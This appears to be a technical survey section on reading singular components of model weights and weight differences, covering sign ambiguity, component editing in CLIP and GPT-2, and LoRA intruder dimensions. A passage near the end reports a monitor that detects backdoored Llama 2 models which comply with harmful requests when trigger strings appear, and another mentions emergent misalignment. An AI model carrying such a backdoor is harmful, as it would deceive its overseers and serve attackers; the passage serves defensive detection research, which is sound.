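Gentile and colleagues used their concept labels to choose which components of CLIP to delete. They tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds often don't match the bird's habitat, so a model that relies on the background makes mistakes. They labelled the writing direction of each of the 4,096 components in the last four layers' value-output matrices with five concepts. They then had GPT-5-mini rate from 1 to 5 how strongly each label related to backgrounds or locations, and set σ to zero for every component that scored at least 3.

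| Edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Delete as many random components (mean of 5 runs) | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Delete whole heads, chosen with an earlier method | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Delete components with background labels | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Accuracy on the worst group, the combination of bird and background on which the model does worst, rose by 22.7 points, while random deletions lowered it by 2.8. The labels therefore clearly contain some correct information about the components. It is less clear how much they contain about individual components, because deleting whole heads gave 20.1 of the 22.7 points, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from finding the right heads. A comparison with random deletions within those heads would have been a harder test of the labels.

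The result also doesn't show what the unlabelled ends contributed, because each deletion removed both ends of a component and the label described only one. If the unlabelled end of a "beach" component helped CLIP recognise feathers, the edit removed that too, and the accuracy shows only the net effect. The edit may also have missed components with a background at their unlabelled end.

Deleting a component has the same effect whichever sign the SVD routine returns, but the choice of which components to delete can depend on that sign. With the opposite sign, the method would have labelled the other end of the component, and GPT-5-mini might have given the component a different score. Gentile and colleagues could measure this effect by flipping every sign, relabelling the vectors and repeating the experiment.

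Their rescaling edits had much smaller effects. For each classification task, they broke the class names into related concepts and scored every component by how closely its label matched them. They then multiplied the component's σ by this score plus a constant, but never by less than 0.8. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures. Random scaling factors lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The edits helped on all three datasets, but the aircraft gain was no larger than the largest loss from random factors. Increasing σ also strengthens both ends, whether or not the unlabelled one helps with the task.

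The edit for unsafe content sets σ to zero if the label scored 4 or 5, and to −1 if it scored 3. Setting σ to −1 is oddly the stronger change, since it makes the component write the opposite of what it wrote before. This change is sign-invariant, but an input that used to make the component write away from the unsafe end now makes it write towards that end. It also discards the original strength, so components with σ = 5 and σ = 0.5 both end up at −1. The edits had little effect. The share of unsafe captions for which the matching safe picture appeared in the top ten results rose from 29.3% to 29.5%, and the corresponding figure with unsafe pictures as queries rose from 38.9% to 40.4%.

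### Swapping "he" and "she"

Ahmad and colleagues write that GPT-2 small has distinct "he" and "she" directions, and that changing a scalar along them flips the predicted pronoun with perfect accuracy. However, their appendix lists four value-output components, in three heads, whose average measurement changes sign with the gender of the prompt's subject.

| Component | Top words of the writing direction | Mean, "he" prompts | Mean, "she" prompts |
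|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 7, second | His, his, He | +0.115 | −0.453 |
| Layer 11, head 8, seventh | his, His, him | +0.134 | −0.412 |
| Layer 10, head 9, first | her, she, She | −0.273 | +0.652 |
| Layer 10, head 9, second | her, she, herself | −0.241 | +0.512 |

The model uses both ends of several axes, rather than a single axis or a separate direction for each pronoun. The two "he" components are more active on "she" prompts, where they write against "he".

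To swap the genders, Ahmad and colleagues replaced each component's measurement, v·x, with a, its average on prompts of the other gender. They added the resulting change, σ(a − v·x)u, to the residual stream after the last layer, so the experiment tests only the direct effect on word scores. The edit is sign-invariant as long as a comes from the same decomposition as u and v. If someone copied the target +0.652 from the table but their SVD routine had returned the layer 10 component with the opposite sign, their edit would move a typical "he" prompt from +0.273 to +0.652, further towards the "he" end.

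They also multiplied the change by factors of up to 20. In the next table, the lead is the correct pronoun's score minus the other pronoun's score. The flip rate includes only prompts for which the model originally predicted the correct pronoun.

| Factor | Lead, "he" prompts | Flipped to "she" | Lead, "she" prompts | Flipped to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | +2.53 | | +2.84 | |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | +1.01 | 4.7% |
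| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

The perfect flips in both directions require amplification. With a factor of 20, the first layer 10 component goes from −0.273 to about 18.2 on a typical "he" prompt, which is 28 times its average on "she" prompts. An output of "she" is unsurprising at that value and is weak evidence about how the model normally selects a pronoun.

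The plain swap is more informative, but it flipped 83.5% of one group and only 4.7% of the other, even though it seems equally strong in both directions. Raising the factor from 1 to 2 lowers the lead by 2.72 on "he" prompts and 2.74 on "she" prompts. Extending these lines back to a factor of zero gives leads of 1.62 and 3.75, whereas the unedited model's leads are 2.53 and 2.84. Ahmad and colleagues also swapped only the "he" components on "he" prompts and only the "she" components on "she" prompts, and those results extrapolate to nearly the same two values. Something other than the swap therefore appears to have moved every prompt by about 0.9 towards "she", a shift the paper doesn't mention. The cause could be a mismatch between the calculations for the edited and unedited scores, which running the edit with a factor of zero would reveal.

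Without that shift, the plain swap would have left "he" and "she" close to a tie in both groups. The "he" score minus the "she" score differs by 5.37 between the two kinds of prompt, and the swap changes it by about 2.7. By this estimate, the swapped components directly account for about half of the difference, which is a lot for only a handful of components.

### Deleting half of a mixture

The components in these experiments may also be mixtures, as in the earlier matrix that stores France→Paris (a→e₁) and Italy→Rome (b→e₂). The second component equals ½(e₁ − e₂)(a − b)ᵀ. Its labelled end might well read "France" and write "Paris", so an analyst could delete it to make the model forget that association. What remains is

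½(e₁ + e₂)(a + b)ᵀ

| Edit | Output for France (Paris, Rome) | Output for Italy (Paris, Rome) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) |
| Delete the second component | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| Delete the first component | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) |
| Reverse the second component | (0.5, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Subtract e₁aᵀ | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

The deletion blurs the two associations without removing either, so each country now produces the same score for Paris and Rome. The score for Paris given France falls from 1 to 0.75, and the score for Rome given Italy falls by the same amount. An analyst who checked only France might wrongly conclude that the edit had worked.

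Deleting the first component damages the facts less, even though its singular value is larger. For France, Paris still scores 0.5 higher than Rome, because the second component carries the whole difference between the capitals. Changing the second component's σ to −σ makes the matrix map France to Rome and Italy to Paris.

The edit that does remove the first association subtracts e₁aᵀ, which isn't a singular component of W. It leaves Italy's score for Rome at 1. (France still gives Rome 0.5, because the two countries overlap.)

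### Controls for an editing claim

An analyst who adds a multiple of u needs to test both signs, as with any steering vector. Deletion has no second sign to test, so the analyst has to add u in each direction separately, as Merullo and colleagues did when they found the two positions.

Random components make a fair comparison only if they change the output by a similar amount. For a deletion, that amount is σ|v·x|, averaged over the test inputs. If the analyst matches only σ, deleting a random component may look harmless just because that component hardly responds to those inputs. The random components should also come from the same heads or layers as the components being tested. For an addition, the analyst can use other writing directions from the same matrix, with the same c. The four pronoun experiments of Ahmad and colleagues include no such comparison, so they don't show what an equally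 large change along other components would do.

The analyst should also measure the concept at the other end of the vector, and preferably report raw scores. If the lead of "he" over "she" falls from 2.5 to −42, the score for "she" could have risen, the score for "he" could have fallen, or both. For a background component in CLIP, the analyst could find the images with the most negative v·x and check whether the edited model still classifies them correctly.

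An edit that passes these tests may still work through a route the model doesn't normally use, a problem known as the subspace illusion. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the contents of their components between pairs of nearly identical prompts, which keeps the measurements at values the model produces by itself. The swap removed 97.5% of the correct name's lead on average, but it changed the model's answer to the other name in only 35% of cases.

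## Interpreting the difference between an edited model and the original

Even a simple edit to a matrix, such as deleting one singular component, can be confusing to interpret. In 2022, Millidge and Black edited a value-output matrix in GPT-2 medium by removing a component whose top words were about writing. When they decomposed the edited matrix to check the result, some of the remaining vectors had the opposite sign, so their top words differed although the edit hadn't touched those components. They had to print the top words for both signs of every vector to show that only the "writing" component was gone.

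### What an edit does to the other components

Subtracting σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ from W leaves the sum of the other terms. Their vectors are still orthonormal, so this sum is a singular value decomposition of the edited matrix. If the singular values all differ, the SVD routine returns these same axes, each one place higher in the list and with an arbitrary sign.

Most edits aren't built from W's singular components, and they can rotate all of its singular vectors at once. For example, if W is a diagonal matrix with 3, 2 and 1 on the diagonal, the edit pqᵀ with p = q = (1, 1, 1)/√3 adds 1/3 to every entry of W and rotates all of its singular vectors.

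| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value before | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After adding pqᵀ | 3.51 | 2.28 | 1.21 |
| Turn of the axis after adding | 22° | 24° | 16° |
| After subtracting pqᵀ | 2.79 | 1.72 | 0.49 |

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, give an exact equation for such cases. For a square W and an edit θpqᵀ, where p and q have length 1, every new singular value λ that differs from the old ones satisfies

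(X − 1/θ)² = P·Q

with

P = Σ (p·uᵢ)² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

Q = Σ (q·vᵢ)² λ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

X = Σ (p·uᵢ)(q·vᵢ) σᵢ/(λ² − σᵢ²)

Flipping the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves P, Q and X unchanged, and so does flipping the signs of both p and q. Replacing θ with −θ changes the equation unless X is zero, which is why adding and subtracting the same edit gave different singular values in the table.

### Matching old and new components

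To find out what an edit changed, an analyst first has to work out which new component corresponds to which old one. The position in the list is a poor guide, since a deletion moves every later component up. A safer procedure is as follows:

1. Decompose both matrices. Put old components in one group if the gaps between their singular values are small compared with the edit, because the edit can rotate them into one another.
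2. For a component in a group of its own, look for the new component whose two vectors have the largest absolute cosines with the old pair.
3. Flip the new pair together if u·u′ is negative. The sign of v·v′ now carries information. If it is positive, the component survived. If it is negative, the edit reversed it.
4. For a larger group, compare the old and new subspaces by their principal angles, and don't match single vectors.
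5. Treat whatever is left over as new, or as a mixture of several old components.

For the isolated components, the matching takes four lines, with a SciPy function that finds the best one-to-one pairing:

```
cu = U.T @ U2                # writing directions
cv = Vh @ Vh2.T              # reading directions
score = cu * cv              # unchanged by joint sign flips
i, j = linear_sum_assignment(-score.abs().numpy())
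```

A score near 1 means the two models have the same component, and a score near −1 means the edit reversed it. The comparison needs to exclude pairs of singular vectors with a singular value of zero, because the two vectors in such a pair can flip sign independently.

Gentile and colleagues match the components of CLIP's attention heads before and after fine-tuning in a similar way. They repeatedly pair the two most similar writing directions that are still unmatched, using absolute cosines, and weight each match by the product of its two singular values. If cₙ is the absolute cosine of the nth pair, the overall similarity is

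√( Σ(cₙσₙσₙ′)² / Σ(σₙσₙ′)² )

This similarity leaves out the reading directions, so it would stay at exactly 1 if fine-tuning turned σuvᵀ into −σuvᵀ, which would make the head write the opposite of what it wrote before. It is also an average over the whole head, so in a head with 64 equal singular values, replacing one writing direction with an entirely new one only lowers the similarity to √(63/64), or about 0.992.

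### New directions after LoRA training

Some of the unmatched singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix can have large singular values despite having a low cosine with every singular vector of the original. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, named these *intruder dimensions*. They examined the top ten singular vectors of each matrix in LLaMA2-7B and RoBERTa. Models trained with LoRA had many intruders, at ranks up to 256 in LLaMA2-7B. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none, for cosine cutoffs from 0.6 to 0.9. A LoRA of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics also had none.

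When the old matrix is square and has full rank, its writing directions are a complete set of axes. An intruder is therefore a combination of those directions, and its squared cosines with them add up to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, each squared cosine is below 0.25, so the intruder must combine at least five old directions.

The paper's formal definition of an intruder uses the signed cosine, but one figure caption refers to the absolute cosine. If training leaves a singular vector unchanged but the decomposition returns it with the opposite sign, its cosine is −1 with the original vector and 0 with all the others, so the formal definition would count it as an intruder. The fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders, so the published counts probably don't have this problem, but code that follows the formal definition literally could. *Beyond LoRA* (2026) defines intruders with the absolute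 cosine.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then reduced the intruders' singular values, an edit that doesn't depend on sign. The models became much better at predicting text like that in their original training, and lost little of what fine-tuning had taught them. The intruders were therefore responsible for much of what LoRA made the models forget. (LoRA still usually forgot less than full fine-tuning did.)

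Whether an intruder appears depends on how strong the update is compared with the matrix it is added to. Xie and Alanwar multiplied 18 trained adapters by a range of factors and recorded the factor at which each layer's first intruder appeared. A formula based on the original singular values and the adapter's largest singular value predicted this number to within a factor of two in 82% of cases. Assigning every layer the median for its adapter scored 83%, but finding the median requires the scans that the formula is meant to replace. The formula was more useful for distinguishing layers with intruders from those without at normal adapter strength. Its mean AUC was 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5.

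At normal strength, the rank-256 adapters had intruders in 0% of layers for OLMo-2, 8 to 17% for Qwen and Llama, 45% for Mamba and 91% for Mistral. Full fine-tuning spreads its change over so many directions that the change stays far below the threshold in every layer.

Below the threshold, an edit can be hard to find in the decomposition of the edited matrix. In the example with the entries 3, 2 and 1, the new first vector has a cosine of 0.93 with the old first vector and 0.83 with the direction of the edit. It therefore looks like a slightly altered old component. Decomposing the difference between the edited and original matrices recovers the edit's direction exactly.

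### The sign of a weight difference

In the example, every entry of the weight difference ΔW is 1/3. Its only component has σ = 1 and either u = v = (1, 1, 1)/√3 or u = v = −(1, 1, 1)/√3.

If someone subtracts the edited matrix from the original instead, the result is

−ΔW = σ₁(−u₁)v₁ᵀ + σ₂(−u₂)v₂ᵀ + …

The singular values and axes are the same as before, but one vector in each pair has flipped sign relative to the other. This flip is undetectable from u alone, because the sign of u is arbitrary.

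The same ambiguity remains when the subtraction is done in the correct order. Deleting a "writing" component σuvᵀ gives ΔW = −σuvᵀ, and adding it to a model that lacked it gives ΔW = +σuvᵀ. In both cases the SVD routine may return a left vector whose top words are about writing. Only the paired right vector then distinguishes removal from addition, since it is −v for removal and v for addition. The sign of that vector can be interpreted only through its inner product with an input x.

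For a given input, a component of ΔW changes the layer's output along u by σ(v·x). An analyst can compare this change with u·Wx, the amount that the original layer wrote along u. Suppose the words at the +u end are about writing:

| Original, u·Wx | Change, σ(v·x) | Edited | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | adds "writing" |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | strengthens it |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | removes it |
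| 3 | −5 | −2 | reverses it |

Flipping the signs of u and v together changes the sign of every number in a row and moves the "writing" words to the −u end, but the description in the last column stays correct. The inputs should be texts where the behaviour in question occurs, because the same component can add along u on one kind of text and subtract along u on another.

Comparing two fine-tuned models raises the same issue. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, trained a small Qwen model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make a model favour the better one. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of them, leaving no overall preference to learn. Altaf first compared the subspaces of the top 16 writing directions of the two weight differences and found an overlap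 of 0.27, nearly the same as the 0.28 between two runs with real preferences. But ΔW and −ΔW have the same subspace, and swapping a pair of answers reverses what it teaches.

Altaf therefore also treated each weight difference as one long list of numbers and took the ordinary cosine. In terms of singular components, this cosine is proportional to

Σ σᵢσⱼ′(uᵢ·uⱼ′)(vᵢ·vⱼ′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of components. It ignores joint sign flips but changes sign if one of the updates does. The cosine was 0.084 between the two real runs, 0.040 between the first real run and the control, and 0.001 between the second real run and the control. So the signed measure separated runs that the overlap of subspaces couldn't. How much of the separation comes from preferences is less clear, because the runs shared some training pairs, and there was only one control run.

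### The factors of a LoRA

If its singular values differ, the components of ΔW are fixed except for their signs. The two matrices that LoRA stores are much freer, since BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A) for any invertible matrix G. At rank one, B is a single column b, A is a single row aᵀ, and G is a number c other than zero, so

baᵀ = (cb)(a/c)ᵀ

Take b = (2, 0) and a = (0, 3). Multiplying b by c = −½ and dividing a by c gives (−1, 0) and (0, −6), which produce the same edit. Setting c = −1 only flips both signs, but any c other than ±1 also changes the lengths. The sign and length of b therefore mean nothing by themselves. The edit determines the two axes and the product of the lengths, which is 6 in both versions and is the edit's singular value.

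At higher ranks, even the axes of the stored columns are arbitrary, because G can mix the columns of B. The first column of BG can be any non-zero vector in their span. At rank 16, G contains 256 free numbers. Training starts from random values of A, so which of the equivalent pairs of B and A it reaches need not be meaningful. Projecting a stored column onto the vocabulary gives words for whatever mixture ended up in that column.

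The SVD of BA removes this freedom, and it can be computed without forming the full matrix:

```
Qb, Rb = torch.linalg.qr(B)
Qa, Ra = torch.linalg.qr(A.T)
u, s, vh = torch.linalg.svd(Rb @ Ra.T)       # r by r
U, S, Vh = Qb @ u, (alpha / r) * s, vh @ Qa.T
```

The factor alpha / r is the constant by which LoRA multiplies BA before adding it to W.

### Adapters that write along one axis

A rank-one adapter adds (a·x)b, where the vector b is the same for every token and only the number a·x varies. An analyst can plot that number for each token to see where the adapter acts. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues did this in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly bad data, such as wrong medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They produced the effect in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using only nine rank-one adapters. By their analysis, six of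 the adapters contributed to general misbehaviour and two specifically to bad medical advice.

The sign of a·x in a plot is meaningful only together with b, because setting c = −1 flips the sign of every plotted value without changing the model.

Adapters of higher rank can also end up writing along one axis. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuned models that draw conclusions not stated in their training data. For example, a model that learned to pick the risky option in many scenarios could afterwards describe itself as risk-taking. They trained a rank-64 LoRA on a single MLP output matrix of Gemma 3 12B and recorded the vector it added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of these vectors had a cosine with an absolute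 value close to 1, so the adapter was using essentially one of the 64 dimensions available to it.

The absolute values of the cosines alone don't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the adapter amounts to a constant steering vector. A constant vector requires cosines near +1, but an adapter that pushed half the tokens towards risk and the other half away from it would produce the same histogram of absolute values.

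Their next experiment is better evidence. They took the first principal component p of the adapter's outputs d, multiplied it by the average of d·p, and added the result to the model in place of the adapter. The arbitrary sign of p doesn't affect this result, because flipping p also flips the sign of the average. If the outputs had pointed both ways along p equally often, the average would have been close to zero and the vector would have had almost no effect. For a task in which the model had to work out that an unnamed function was 3x + 2, such vectors reproduced the adapter's effect in early layers, though less reliably.

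The word lists are also better supported than those for a singular vector alone. For a model trained to choose safe options, Wang and colleagues scaled each of the adapter's outputs on real text to length 1, averaged them, and projected the average onto the vocabulary. The top ten tokens included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", along with words for reducing in Chinese and Kannada. Since the average comes from actual outputs, these words describe the end of the direction that the adapter used on that text. The vectors for the other tasks gave no readable lists.

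They also trained steering vectors directly, without a LoRA. Vectors trained for the same function from different random seeds learned the task but had low cosine similarities with one another. A direction found in one fine-tuned model is therefore one way of producing the behaviour, and another training run may find a different one.

### Monitoring both ends

Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor for fine-tuned models does not require choosing a sign for each writing direction, because it flags cosines both above and below the normal range. For each layer, it covers the top 20 writing directions from the weight difference of the attention output matrix and the top 20 from that of W_out. The normal ranges come from running the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations.

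Suppose n − 1 ordinary conversations have set the range for each direction. A new ordinary conversation is equally likely to take any place in the order, so it has a 1/n chance of falling below the range and a 1/n chance of falling above it. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4% with 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on Llama 2 models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains a trigger. The next table gives the share of triggered conversations that the monitor flagged from the prompt alone and after the model had answered. The last column is the false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations.

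| Training | Trigger | Flagged from prompt | Flagged after answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any one of those three | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | a discussion of OpenAI | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | one rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
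| Full fine-tuning | two rare words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | either of two rare words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | one rare string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

These are strong results for a method that needs no examples of the trigger. The paper's summary gives a range of 93 to 100%, but this leaves out the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weaker result there to the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so had probably already widened the method's ranges. To check, they trained another LoRA with three rare trigger words. The share flagged from the prompt rose to 53%, but the share flagged after the answer rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words seem to explain at most part of the weakness.

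The monitor also worked unevenly on models trained to forget a topic. It flagged 91% of completed conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of completed conversations about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in a model trained to forget those topics.

Zhong and Raghunathan again treat the two ends separately when finding out what a direction is about. They ran a million conversations through instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. For each direction, they collected the 30 conversations with the highest cosines and the 30 with the lowest, and had GPT-5.1 summarise ten from each set in at most ten words. GPT-5.1 summarised the low end of one Qwen direction as "Sentence-final invitations, reassurances, or emphasis", but the high end only as fragments of words in several languages. A method that described only one end of each direction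 would have had an even chance of missing the interpretable end.

Sampling ten conversations also guards against reading too much into the most extreme one. At the low end of one Llama direction, the most extreme conversation and one other were about Chinese politics, but the remaining eight were about unrelated subjects such as programming and Japanese grammar.

The labels describe conversations whose activations lie far along u in the fine-tuned model. Other layers also write along u, so the labels don't show whether fine-tuning put those activations there, or whether it pushed them further out or pulled them back. The sign of σ(v·x) on the same conversations would show which way ΔW moved them.

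Zhong and Raghunathan checked some of the labels against the models' behaviour. Qwen had 26 directions with emoji in their labels, while OLMo had one and Llama had two. Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This supports the labels as a description of the fine-tuned models. It is weaker evidence about what fine-tuning changed, because it compares the three fine-tuned models with each other rather than with their originals.

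### Concepts in a weight difference

Gentile and colleagues examine more directly what fine-tuning adds. They trained the last four layers of CLIP to recognise flower species, pet breeds or bird species, once with full fine-tuning and once with a rank-8 LoRA. By their similarity measure, the heads' writing directions hardly changed under either method. They then decomposed ΔW and described each of its writing directions as a sum of five concepts. GPT-5-mini judged most of these descriptions relevant to the training subject. The concepts included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower" for the flower model, "english bulldog" and "egyptian mau" for the pet model, and "black catbird" for the bird model.

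They conclude that fine-tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds few new ones. The stable LoRA results may be compatible with the intruders that Shuttleworth and colleagues found, despite the apparent conflict. One intruder would barely change a similarity averaged over a whole head. Intruders also appear only when an update is strong enough relative to the matrix it changes, and the updates from short training at rank 8 may have been too weak.

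The descriptions of ΔW are good evidence that its components reflect the subject of the training. They would be more convincing with a baseline, such as the share of the bird model's descriptions that GPT-5-mini would judge relevant to flowers. The descriptions also cover only one end of each direction. A component labelled "english bulldog" could make a head write more or less along that direction for pictures of bulldogs, and finding out which requires measuring v·x on such pictures.

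### Comparing a difference with noise

Even a matrix of random numbers has singular components, so the components of ΔW need a baseline for comparison. Altaf makes this argument for measures of rank, which researchers use to judge whether fine-tuning made a small, focused change or a diffuse one. The table shows averages over the matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The *stable rank* is the sum of all σ² divided by σ₁², shown as a share of the full rank.

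| Weight difference from | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Stable rank | Energy in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 97.3% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Wikipedia articles | 97.2% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| The same articles with their words shuffled | 94.1% | 4.2% | 9.0% |
| DPO, real preferences | 96.6% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| DPO, half of the pairs swapped | 96.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Random numbers | 99.6% | 43.6% | 0.6% |

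Instruction tuning looks almost like noise in the first column, but its value in the second is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both are correct, because each weight difference has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the first measure mostly counts the weak ones.

The noise baseline can help someone interpreting single components decide where to stop. The largest singular value of an m-by-n matrix of independent random numbers of typical size s is about s(√m + √n), so the first component of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of such numbers holds about 0.1% of the energy. A component of ΔW with a larger share is stronger than random numbers of the same total size would be likely to produce.

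A component can pass this test without being meaningful. The update from training on shuffled words has the strongest first component in the table, although that text offers little to learn beyond word frequencies. A strong first component also doesn't show that a model learned preferences, since the DPO run with swapped pairs has nearly the same one.

Altaf also found that rounding, or subtracting the wrong model, can make a weight difference misleading before anyone decomposes it. Models are often stored in a format that keeps about three significant digits, and in the final training stage of OLMo 2 1B, only 3% of the singular values of ΔW were larger than rounding alone could produce. In another case, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B did not descend from the main published version of the base model, but the difference between the two still had a stable rank 4.4 times below noise,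 much like a real update. The mistake was clear from the cosine between the two models' full weights, which was 0.00, while a base model and its fine-tuned version normally have a cosine of 0.99 or more.

A baseline is just as necessary for claims that fine-tuning changed little. An earlier study found that post-training barely alters the effective rank of a model's weights and took this as a sign that the training was superficial. Effective rank measures how evenly the singular values are spread. Altaf added random numbers to each matrix of Qwen3-0.6B, scaled to match the size of that matrix's real post-training update. The effective rank changed by only 0.5%, but accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell from 59.5% to about 5%. The real update changed the effective rank by 0.13% and turned the base model into a working assistant.
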